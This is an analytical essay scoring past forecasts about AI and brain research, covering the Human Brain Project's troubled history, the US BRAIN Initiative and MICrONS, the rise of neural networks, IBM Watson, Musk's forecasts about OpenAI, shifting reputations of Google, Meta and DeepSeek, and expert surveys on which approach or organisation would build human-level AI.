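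According to Waldrop, in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, Markram had sat on the advisory group that endorsed the flagship scheme and then organised his own entry. A jury of 25 experts chose two winners from six finalists. The Commission never published the jurors' names, and it is certain only that at least one was a neuroscientist. In January 2013 the Commission announced that the winners were the Human Brain Project and a project on the material graphene. Abbott (2013) reported in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* that the Commission would pay about half of the €1 billion. The rest was to come mostly from national funders.

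The project started in October 2013 and was in trouble within a year. Markram and two colleagues on its executive committee planned to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the core program. Eighteen laboratories left. On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, which about 800 people eventually signed. The signatories said the project was "not on course" and asked for an independent review. They said they would not apply for the partner funding on which half the budget depended if the Commission refused.

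Their scientific case is clearest in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), a commentary by two neuroscientists, one of whom had signed the letter. They thought large simulations made sense only if the simulations were constrained by data and tested precise hypotheses. The project had no wiring map to guide its models and no biological hypotheses to test. Supporters had pointed out that biologists also attacked the Human Genome Project before it succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and that its problems were mostly technological.

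The project's board set up a mediation in September 2014, and the 27-member committee reported in March 2015. All but two members sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee found that Markram and two others controlled the board and the distribution of money, and that some of the money went to their own work. Markram also belonged to every advisory board meant to advise him. The committee wanted fewer, more achievable goals and wanted cognitive neuroscience restored to the project. The board had already voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported, and Markram lost his place in the leadership.

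Under new managers the project became more like a software and data service. In 2016 it opened six platforms for brain simulation, robotics, computing and other work, and later combined them as EBRAINS, a website where researchers can find brain data and run models. Katrin Amunts, who made brain maps at the Jülich research centre in Germany, was scientific director from 2016 until the project closed in September 2023. The project spent €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

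### Two verdicts on the same ten years

*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a Nature article on the project's end reprinted by Scientific American, reported that the project had not simulated the whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, who was still a member, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like". Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the open letter, had expected ten years' work to produce a conceptual breakthrough but did not find one.

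A panel of five outside experts reached a very different conclusion in a report for the European Commission, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). They praise the project's human brain atlas, which contains more than 200 maps and is possibly the most complete of its kind. They also credit the project with simulation tools that work at several scales, and with progress on neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons to save energy. They count more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. They think EBRAINS, which has more than 1,000 datasets and about 8,500 returning users, could transform brain research.

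These verdicts barely conflict on the facts. The panel took the project's objective to be a shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience, which now exists. It noted that the project had exceeded its targets on 9 of its 15 performance indicators, especially those counting institutions that used or contributed to EBRAINS. The project had chosen these indicators itself. Frégnac and Wolf wanted to know whether anyone understood the brain as a whole any better. The panel accepted that the brain "is still not fully understood", but it did not assess Markram's chart.

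The panel judged the project by its infrastructure, which the original grant proposal had also promised, but as the means to a larger end, "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The panel quotes this sentence but assesses only the infrastructure. This is a fair way to judge what European neuroscientists got for the money. A judgment of the 2013 decision also has to consider the larger goal, because the simulated brain made the project famous. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

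Some of the medical work may matter more than either verdict implies. Project researchers built computer models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures start, and a trial of the method recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. The panel was still waiting for the results in 2024. The models treat each brain region as a unit, so they draw little on Markram's plan to work upwards from single cells.

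The project did not come close to leading in AI, and Markram gave different accounts of whether it was meant to. In 2012 he wrote that a virtual brain would inspire brainlike computers and intelligent robots. He said that machines still struggled to use the context of a scene, and that computing needed a "radically new strategy" because of its energy use. He later said that he had never set out to build an artificial intelligence. Language models have since overtaken people on many mental tasks without copying the brain in any detail. His argument about energy has held up better. Schons estimates that a fruit fly lives for sixty days on the energy that a modern AI model uses in a tenth of a second.

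### The American programs

President Obama announced the US BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, three months after the Commission's decision. Early reports described it as being as bold as Markram's plan. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Bringing a virtual brain to life*, the administration was expected to propose spending up to $3 billion over ten years on technologies to track the electrical activity of every neuron in the brain. Many American neuroscientists, like their European colleagues, were sceptical.

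The government then let the sceptics help write the plan. Fifteen neuroscientists held public workshops for a year and designed a program to develop better tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, with separate teams competing for grants under ordinary peer review. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reported a request to Congress for $4.5 billion over 12 years and noted that, unlike the European project, the initiative had no central model that all the research had to support.

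The initiative has had a much better reputation since, probably in part because of its open management. Another reason is that a program to develop tools is very unlikely to miss its goal. It is still far from the early talk of tracking every neuron. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 found no publication that recorded every neuron in the brain of any animal, even a worm. The best recordings in mice cover 1 or 2% of neurons, and in humans the share rounds to zero. Since the initiative's purpose was to help neuroscience and medicine, it would be unfair to rate it lower for not producing AI.

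The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, did want AI from its program, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). Researchers were to record the neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, map the wiring of the same tissue, and use what they learned about the circuit to improve machine learning. This is the second route to AI, the one Hassabis favoured, with far more anatomical detail than a brain scanner can provide.

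MICrONS succeeded as neuroscience. The consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons, or about 0.1% of those in a mouse's brain, six to ten times a second for about two hours. The cubic millimetre it imaged is still the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to trace its connections. The promised benefit to machine learning is less clear. The leading AI systems of the past few years are language models, which Schons describes as having "a very different architecture" from brains. Their designers trained them on huge quantities of text and did not need a map of the visual cortex.

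The most complete wiring maps, or connectomes, are of a much smaller animal, the fruit fly. In October 2024 researchers published the first full map of an adult fly's brain, from a female with about 140,000 neurons. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, followed in late 2025. Before the fly maps, the only adult animal with a complete map was a worm with about 300 neurons.

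Almost at once, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the female fly's map to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons, which they tested successfully against what biologists already knew about the circuits for feeding and grooming. The model combined simple neurons with real wiring, nearly the reverse of Blue Brain's elaborate neurons and guessed wiring. The result supports Seung's 2012 argument that in larger brains, which have many neurons of each type, the connections carry most of the information, though feeding and grooming are a small part of what a fly does.

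### Brain emulation in 2025

Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation Report, does not consider any existing brain model biologically faithful. Models of worms, young zebrafish and flies cover the whole brain, but Schons says even the simulated worm can't really crawl. Models of mammals usually cover one area, and their builders have to assume much of the wiring. None of these models would pass what some neuroscientists call an embodied Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell recordings of the real animal from those of its digital copy.

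Simulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram, which biologists have had for the worm since 1986. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but running a model also requires knowing how each neuron responds and whether each connection excites or inhibits, which is difficult to measure in worms. In more detailed models, a single realistic neuron can have 50,000 adjustable numbers, and several incompatible settings often fit the available data equally well. A model can therefore match every experiment its builders have tried and still work differently from the brain.

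Cost is the other obstacle. Software traces neurons through millions of microscope images, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two into one, and people have to correct the mistakes. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to correct, and a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours. Schons estimates that mapping a mouse neuron costs more than $1,000 in total. At that rate, mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would cost over $70 billion, almost nine times what he estimates the world spent on basic neuroscience in the past ten years.

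The cost of mapping a mouse brain could fall quickly. Processing the images would have taken 1,000 graphics processors 226 years in 2022, but newer software and chips had cut this to one or two years by 2025. If AI also learns to do the corrections, a mouse connectome could become affordable much sooner than current prices would indicate. Recording brain activity is improving more slowly, and on current trends Schons does not expect good recordings of a whole mouse brain until late this century, if ever. Emulating a human brain is further off still, and AI already has many of the abilities that people once hoped to get from such an emulation.

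### What a reader could have known in 2013

McCarthy asked whether anyone was making the discoveries that the Fifth Generation needed. The same question would have worked well for the brain programs too. Markram's plan depended on finding rules that could replace a wiring map, and nobody had shown that such rules were good enough for even one region of a rat's brain. Biologists had known the worm's wiring for more than 25 years, but no one had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. Seung had made both points in print by 2012.

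Markram's dates were another warning. In 2009 he promised a simulated human brain by 2019, but by 2012 his chart put it in 2023, so the target had slipped four years in three years. The chart also put a complete rodent brain in 2014, one year after the award. The Commission could have used that milestone as an early test and made most of the later money depend on meeting it.

Some evidence did favour Blue Brain. It had met its first milestones. A four-member review panel, including two outspoken sceptics of Markram's approach, had examined it for the board that oversees EPFL, and the board then endorsed it enthusiastically. Computers were also improving about as fast as the plan required. These were reasons to keep funding Blue Brain as a research project, but they did little to support a forecast of a complete human brain in ten years. A careful reader should have given that forecast no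 more than a few percent chance of coming true.

The critics are harder to score, because much of what they said was not a forecast. Rodney Douglas, co-director of a neuroscience institute in Zurich, wanted many different ideas in the field and feared that one project would absorb scarce money. This argument about how to fund science would have been just as good if Markram had succeeded. Douglas also had an interest in the outcome, since Switzerland would have to pay a substantial share of the costs. The open letter was mostly about management and openness. It warned of a "significant risk" that the project would miss its goals, but gave no probability and did not specify which goals.

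Some predictions were definite enough to check. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave the project's databases empty, but this did not happen. Kevan Martin, Douglas's co-director, was much more accurate. In early 2012 he wrote that he could not imagine anyone obtaining Blue Brain's level of detail from "more than a few regions of the rodent brain in the next decade". The Human Brain Project's final brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, describes its mouse-brain modelling as focusing on four major regions.

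At least one critic forecast the outcome before the Commission chose the project. This is modest evidence of skill, since anyone who said "no" to every ten-year plan to build a mind would have been right about both this project and the Fifth Generation. Martin's forecast deserves more credit than a blanket "no" because he also predicted roughly how far the work would get.

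## Companies and research groups that were misjudged

Predicting failure for every ambitious AI plan would have been badly wrong about neural networks, which most AI researchers had given up on about a decade before the technique came to dominate the field.

### Neural networks before 2012

Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, with money from a government research council and CIFAR, both Canadian; CIFAR is a research institute. A year earlier he had helped popularise backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers. The computer compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the error. It adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples.

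Neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on handwriting. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a system built by Hinton's former colleague Yann LeCun at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. But the networks did poorly on larger, more complex images. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers preferred support vector machines, which were easier to use and had a better mathematical theory, although they learn only one layer of weights.

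In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton described two bets between Larry Jackel of Bell Labs and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines. In 1995 Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory explaining why large neural networks worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet against this, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second. If Vapnik had said "few serious researchers" instead of "nobody", he would have been right about 2005, but his forecast would still have been a poor guide to 2012.

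CIFAR continued its funding, and in 2004 it accepted a proposal from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a program on how brains and machines learn to see. Hinton led the program for ten years. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, lists LeCun and Sebastian Seung, the critic of Blue Brain, among the early members. The article is CIFAR's own account of its success, but the dates support it. The program was small, with 28 participants at its first summer school in 2005.

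Most computer vision specialists still thought people had to design vision systems by hand. Around 2012, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought could teach them nothing about designing a vision system. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) then reported a result that changed the specialists' minds. In a contest to label photographs, the network's five best guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

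The network that Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest differed little in design from Yann LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with 60,000 in one of his. It also had far more training data, drawn from Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet collection of 14 million labelled pictures. A mentor had told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton and the two students.

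The sceptics were right that the neural networks of the 1990s and 2000s did not work on hard images, but they were wrong to blame the method. Hinton blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small. If computing power doubled every two years, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck had assumed, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, so the lack of speed was likely to be solved.

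Hinton's own reasons were only partly reliable. In 1992 he predicted that research on artificial networks would "converge on the methods discovered by evolution", leading to many new applications and a sudden understanding of a great deal of data about the brain. The applications have appeared, but most of the understanding has not. Henry Markram also reasoned from the brain's example, which led him to start a brain simulation that he never finished.

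### IBM after Watson

In February 2011, twenty months before the ImageNet result, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. AI experts called this even more extraordinary than IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. The next day, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. But *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that Watson's lead scientist, David Ferrucci, warned colleagues that his team had engineered the machine for a trivia game and that it could not answer everything.

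IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* reports that in October 2013 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told executives that Watson should bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. Watson's total revenue up to then was under $100 million. Even starting from $100 million a year, the goal required growth of 58% a year for a decade. Outsiders were hopeful too, and The Economist (2014) reported talk that Watson might make enough money to rescue IBM from its growth problem. IBM put $1 billion into a new Watson division.

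At the required rate, Watson would have earned about $250 million in 2015. One analyst estimated that it earned under $200 million that year, but IBM would not publish a figure. David Kenny, the Watson division's general manager, said that "IBM has the lead in cognitive computing", the company's term for AI (Darrow, 2016, *IBM Vows Transparency on Financial Reporting, With One Big Exception*). In June 2017, *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017) described Watson as "very long on promise", with unclear results. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business, reportedly for more than $1 billion. It kept the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). By then, IBM was well behind Amazon, Microsoft and Google in AI.

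The quiz was a demanding test of one skill, but IBM and its admirers treated it as evidence about many others. Little carried over to the cancer product. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the product's recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who laboriously entered how doctors should treat patients with particular characteristics, and not from patterns Watson had found in patient data. This was closer to an expert system of the 1980s than to the neural networks that were by then winning every image contest. The ImageNet result was already more than three years old when Kenny claimed the lead in early 2016, so there was evidence at the time to doubt him.

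### Elon Musk's 0%

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk as co-chair and its largest early donor. Musk had feared DeepMind for some time. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which he wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." A lawsuit later made much of his correspondence public, and *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* collects it with dates.

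On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, sent Elon Musk a count of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

Karpathy advised Musk to attach OpenAI to Tesla. AI's core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s, he wrote, and anyone could copy a published improvement. Progress came mainly from computing power and data, so the winner would be whoever could pay for them. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were about $250 million, which its parent company, Alphabet, could easily afford out of a profit of about $20 billion. OpenAI could not raise money on that scale. Karpathy expected Tesla to have working self-driving cars to sell in two or three years, and he could see no other way to match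 Google's funding within a decade. Musk forwarded the message, calling it "exactly right", and said Tesla was the only path that could even hope to compete. Musk left OpenAI's board the month after Karpathy's message.

In the best-known forecast, on 26 December 2018, Musk put the probability of OpenAI "being relevant to DeepMind/Google" at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". A less redacted copy of the message at Tech Emails shows that he thought humanity's future was in the hands of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

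In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, then the most capable language model, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. People often quote Musk's 0% forecast for OpenAI without its condition that the company's resources not change dramatically. Scored that way, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. But OpenAI's resources did change. Nine days before Musk emailed the forecast, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told him he was working on a deal to move its computing to Microsoft, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. On a strict reading, the condition was not met, so the forecast doesn't count.

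This is too lenient on Musk. He had said OpenAI would need billions a year, and it produced GPT-3 with far less. His February claim that only Tesla could compete was also wrong. Karpathy was right that computing power would be decisive but wrong to pick Tesla, like the hypothetical ministry that backed neural networks but funded the wrong laboratory.

Microsoft's executives were almost as doubtful as Musk. GeekWire, drawing on more than 200 court documents, reports that in 2017 they turned down OpenAI's request for computers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2 because supplying them would cost too much. OpenAI took the project to Google. In January 2018 Harry Shum, Microsoft's head of AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough" towards human-level AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company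 as a supplier of interchangeable chips.

Scott changed his mind in 2019, after he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and became "very, very worried". Bill Gates still wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and Scott decided to invest in OpenAI because they found its work on large language models more promising than the alternatives. They judged that approach well. By April 2022, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to an email reported by GeekWire.

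### Early believers and their other bets

OpenAI's founders agreed with Karpathy about computing power. In early 2017, they concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year (OpenAI, 2024). One message in the email collection explains why computing had started to matter more. Large clusters had been useful mainly for running many experiments side by side, which helped little, so a university could keep up with Google. It became harder for universities to keep up once researchers could use a whole cluster to run a single big experiment quickly.

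The founders were less sure what to scale up. Their belief in scale produced GPT-3, but also several projects that led to much less. In January 2018 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the "credible path" for software was self-play, in which programs improve by competing with one another. Altman's update of December 2018 discussed Dota and robot hands before language, where he hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" the following year. By 2021 OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team.

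In January 2020, the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with size, which gave better evidence for them. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in computing power, over a more than millionfold range. People could then argue for bigger models by extending a measured trend. The trend did not show which abilities a lower loss would bring, or which company would pay for the next tenfold increase.

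Early believers also misjudged how much money AI would require. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that there was reason to believe human-level AI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. The company has since committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud alone, although much of that will go toward serving customers.

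DeepMind's first backers included Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, who both invested years before Google bought the company in 2014. Musk said that year that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. For the same reason he invested in Vicarious, a Californian company that wanted to build human-like intelligence on principles taken from the brain, and Thiel's fund backed it too. Vicarious never came close to leading, and Alphabet bought it in 2022 for about $100 million. Both investors saw early that AI would matter, but they could not tell from this which of the two companies to prefer.

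In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews dismissed a circle of people worried about advanced AI, but he now thinks they deserve much more trust. He says in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had relied on mainstream institutions to notice anything important and had distrusted arguments that extrapolated far into the future. Several people he met that year went on to prominent careers in AI. He concedes that similar reasoning has failed elsewhere, as with the Extropians, a group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong. He also works for a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk. These people had predicted that AI would be important, which is easier than predicting that a particular new company would join the top research labs, as the State of AI Report did for Anthropic in 2021.

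### Google written off, Meta talked up

Musk, Karpathy and Scott had thought Google was far ahead. Opinion reversed within weeks of ChatGPT's release, even though Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT uses. In December 2022 Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, wrote that Google might be only a year or two away from total disruption, because AI would replace its page of search results. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day after its chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement.

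Google's search revenue was still growing two years after Buchheit's warning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Arena in March 2025. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Google's managers had reportedly used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

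Google's critics mistook its late product for a lack of ability. Karpathy's 2018 email listed Google's advantages as its own AI chips, huge profits, and about a third of all research in the field. Google still had the chips and the profits in 2023, but its AI work was split between its two main laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them that April.

Meta's reputation rose as Google's fell. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI would win, because outsiders were improving freely available models so fast. The engineer called Meta the clear winner because much of that work built on its Llama models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry starting the following year.

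He had reason to be confident, because the newest Llama was close to the best closed models and Meta was buying Nvidia's AI chips by the hundred thousand. But Llama 4 disappointed developers when it came out in April 2025, and the version that scored near the top of Arena was not the one people could download. Meta postponed its largest model. In June it paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief in charge of a new laboratory. Gul still counts Meta among the companies investing heavily in models, but not among the three leaders.

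### DeepSeek before January 2025

In June 2023 Sam Altman told an audience in Delhi that a team with $10 million had no hope of competing with OpenAI at training large general models, though it should try anyway. Eighteen months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had used about $5.6 million of chip time. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek had more than $10 million to work with, so V3 did not refute Altman's claim, although many people thought it did.

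Specialists had noticed DeepSeek before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Gul writes that hardly anyone had heard of the company until then, which is true of investors and the public. But the newsletter ChinaTalk called it the quiet giant leading China's AI race in a November 2024 article, and DeepSeek had released models and detailed technical reports throughout that year. It had grown out of a side project at a hedge fund, which had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips before the United States restricted their export. Because the fund paid for everything, DeepSeek did not appear in the usual lists of well-financed startups.

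Investors then overreacted. They feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips, but by Matthews's figures, spending on AI infrastructure is on course to reach $650–700 billion in 2026. DeepSeek did not take the overall lead either, and Gul now calls it one of the minor players in a crowded Chinese field.

### Reputation, computing power and the will to concentrate it

IBM in 2011 and the vision researchers who rejected LeCun's paper had earned their standing with methods that neural networks were about to overtake. Reputation reflects past success, so it is least useful just after a change of method. A forecaster in 2013 would have done better to ask who was already good at training large neural networks. The answer would have favored Google, which had just hired Hinton, over IBM.

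People who judged programs by their budgets made a different mistake, because they considered the resources a program had and not those it could get. OpenAI received less than $135 million in donations in all its years as a non-profit, and its later lead depended on Microsoft's computers. DeepSeek's chips came from a hedge fund. Hinton's students needed only two graphics cards, because in 2012 nobody else in the contest was using even that much computing power on a neural network.

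OpenAI's willingness to concentrate computing power on one big model probably explains part of its lead over Google between 2020 and 2023, though outsiders cannot see how either company divided its machines. Such willingness is clearly not enough by itself. Meta had the chips and a chief executive determined to use them, and IBM committed $1 billion and 2,000 staff to Watson, but neither took the lead.

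Selection bias affects these cases too. Observers correctly wrote off many small laboratories, and Vicarious is one of the few still remembered. OpenAI's rise is therefore a reason to give outsiders a probability above zero, but not to bet on them in general. Karpathy named Apple and Amazon as examples of large companies that OpenAI might join instead of Tesla, and thought neither would work. He did not mention Microsoft, which had been OpenAI's main cloud supplier since 2016.

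## What experts said when asked which approach or organisation would get there

Surveys avoid some of the selection bias in stories like those of IBM and OpenAI, because organisers collect the answers before anyone knows the outcome. But surveys of AI experts are usually about when machines will reach some milestone. Very few have included questions about who will get there or by which approach.

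### Industry, academia or the military

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, polled the participants in its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. The institute asked what type of organisation would first build a human-level machine, defined as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents gave probabilities for industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other".

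Experts gave industry, academia and the military the highest probabilities, with no statistically significant difference between them. They generally gave small groups and open-source projects less. Sandberg and Bostrom published the probabilities only as a chart, but if the top three were about equal, industry cannot have received more than about a third. A third would be a weak preference, though higher than the 17% industry would get if all six answers were equally likely.

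Industry looks like the right answer so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists six developers in Arena's top tier in March 2026, all of them companies: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The 2011 question is still open, because it was about a machine that can do virtually everything, and a government could yet take over a leading laboratory. One participant noted that military AI draws on industry and academia, and the 2011 report suggests that states would quickly take control of any breakthrough that looked strategic. In practice companies took control first, as Google did with Hinton's university team.

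Organisations could also move between the categories. OpenAI might have counted as a small independent group in 2015, but it now counts as industry. DeepMind was a young start-up at the time of the survey. A respondent who put 15% on small groups could fairly claim some credit for anticipating both.

Only one question in the survey was resolved soon enough to score. A month before IBM's Watson played *Jeopardy!*, the median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance of winning, with answers ranging from 30% to 90%. Watson won, so the median earns a Brier score of 0.126, against 0.25 for a coin toss. This is a respectable result, but it covers a single question that has little to do with picking programs. Philosophers, AI researchers and other academics did not differ significantly on Watson or on who would build human-level AI, so the survey gives no sign that technical training changed people's picks.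 Sandberg wrote in a 2011 blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?*, that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

### Seventeen boxes to tick

The Oxford participants were just as divided about the approach. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a brain, 8 of 32 people chose whole brain emulation, 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one. These counts are not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

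Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran a larger poll between November 2012 and May 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 549 people and received 170 replies. Of these, 72 came from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 from the 100 most cited living authors in the field, and 26 from the Greek association for AI. Response rates ranged from 65% at the AGI conferences to 10% in the Greek association.

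The poll asked which approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 boxes as they liked. These are ten of them:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Methods drawn from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
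| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The percentages in the table are the shares of respondents who ticked each box, and the 40% for neural networks is not an estimate of their chance of success. The percentages for all 17 boxes add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Someone ticking that many at random would choose any given box 28% of the time. Compared with that 28%, neural networks did fairly well, and logic, the Fifth Generation's approach, did badly.

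Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets together produced the ImageNet result, which came only about a month before Müller and Bostrom sent their first invitations. The three are fourth, fifth and sixth in the table, which is not bad given how unfashionable neural networks had been. But we can't tell from the published percentages how many people ticked all three, and a respondent who ticked neural networks along with four rival approaches had not predicted which one would succeed.

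Müller and Bostrom found only one significant difference between the groups, which was over whole brain emulation. None of the most cited researchers ticked it, whereas 46% of the AGI conference participants did. Those participants supplied about two-thirds of its ticks. Without them, its share would have been about 16% instead of 29%, so its respectable place in the table is due in good part to who was invited and who replied. Given how brain emulation has fared, the most cited researchers look right so far.

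The eminent group did not stand out on neural networks. It had only 29 members, and a standard test would have detected only a gap of roughly 20 percentage points or more between the share of them choosing neural networks and everyone else's, so they may have been somewhat better or somewhat worse. They also had the advantage of receiving their invitations in May 2013, seven months after the ImageNet result. Müller and Bostrom chose them by career citations and describe them as older than the average academic. They knew the field well, but many had earned their citations with older methods.

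Some answers suggest that respondents did not read the list very carefully. About 30 people ticked the box for "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 10%, and only seven said that it would never reach 50%. Most of those who ticked the box must therefore have given dates for such a machine, so they either contradicted themselves or understood the box differently.

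The wording makes other answers hard to score. Cognitive science is a field, and it is unclear what would count as a contribution from it. An integrated cognitive architecture is a single design that combines functions such as memory, perception and reasoning. In 2012 this usually meant a hand-built system, but someone could now argue that a language model with memory and software tools qualifies. People who ticked "completely unknown" methods could also argue that they were right, because Google's researchers didn't publish the transformer until 2017, although it is a neural network.

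Müller and Bostrom did not rely much on these answers. They called the options "an eclectic mix" and asked the question partly to make people think about what such a machine would need before estimating when it would arrive. They also wanted to know whether people who favoured a particular approach expected earlier or later dates, and found no relevant link.

Self-selection is a problem for any poll of this kind. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field, and changes in wording can produce substantially different answers. Hubert Dreyfus, the critic of early AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and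 got three more answers. Those three did not give especially late dates for human-level machines, but three people are too few to conclude much from, and the comparison covered dates, not approaches.

### Two lists of projects

Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to find every project in the world that was working towards AGI, rather than asking for opinions. Their lists show which organisations a careful observer would have considered candidates. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, using a wider search that included a database of start-ups and a site where programmers share code.

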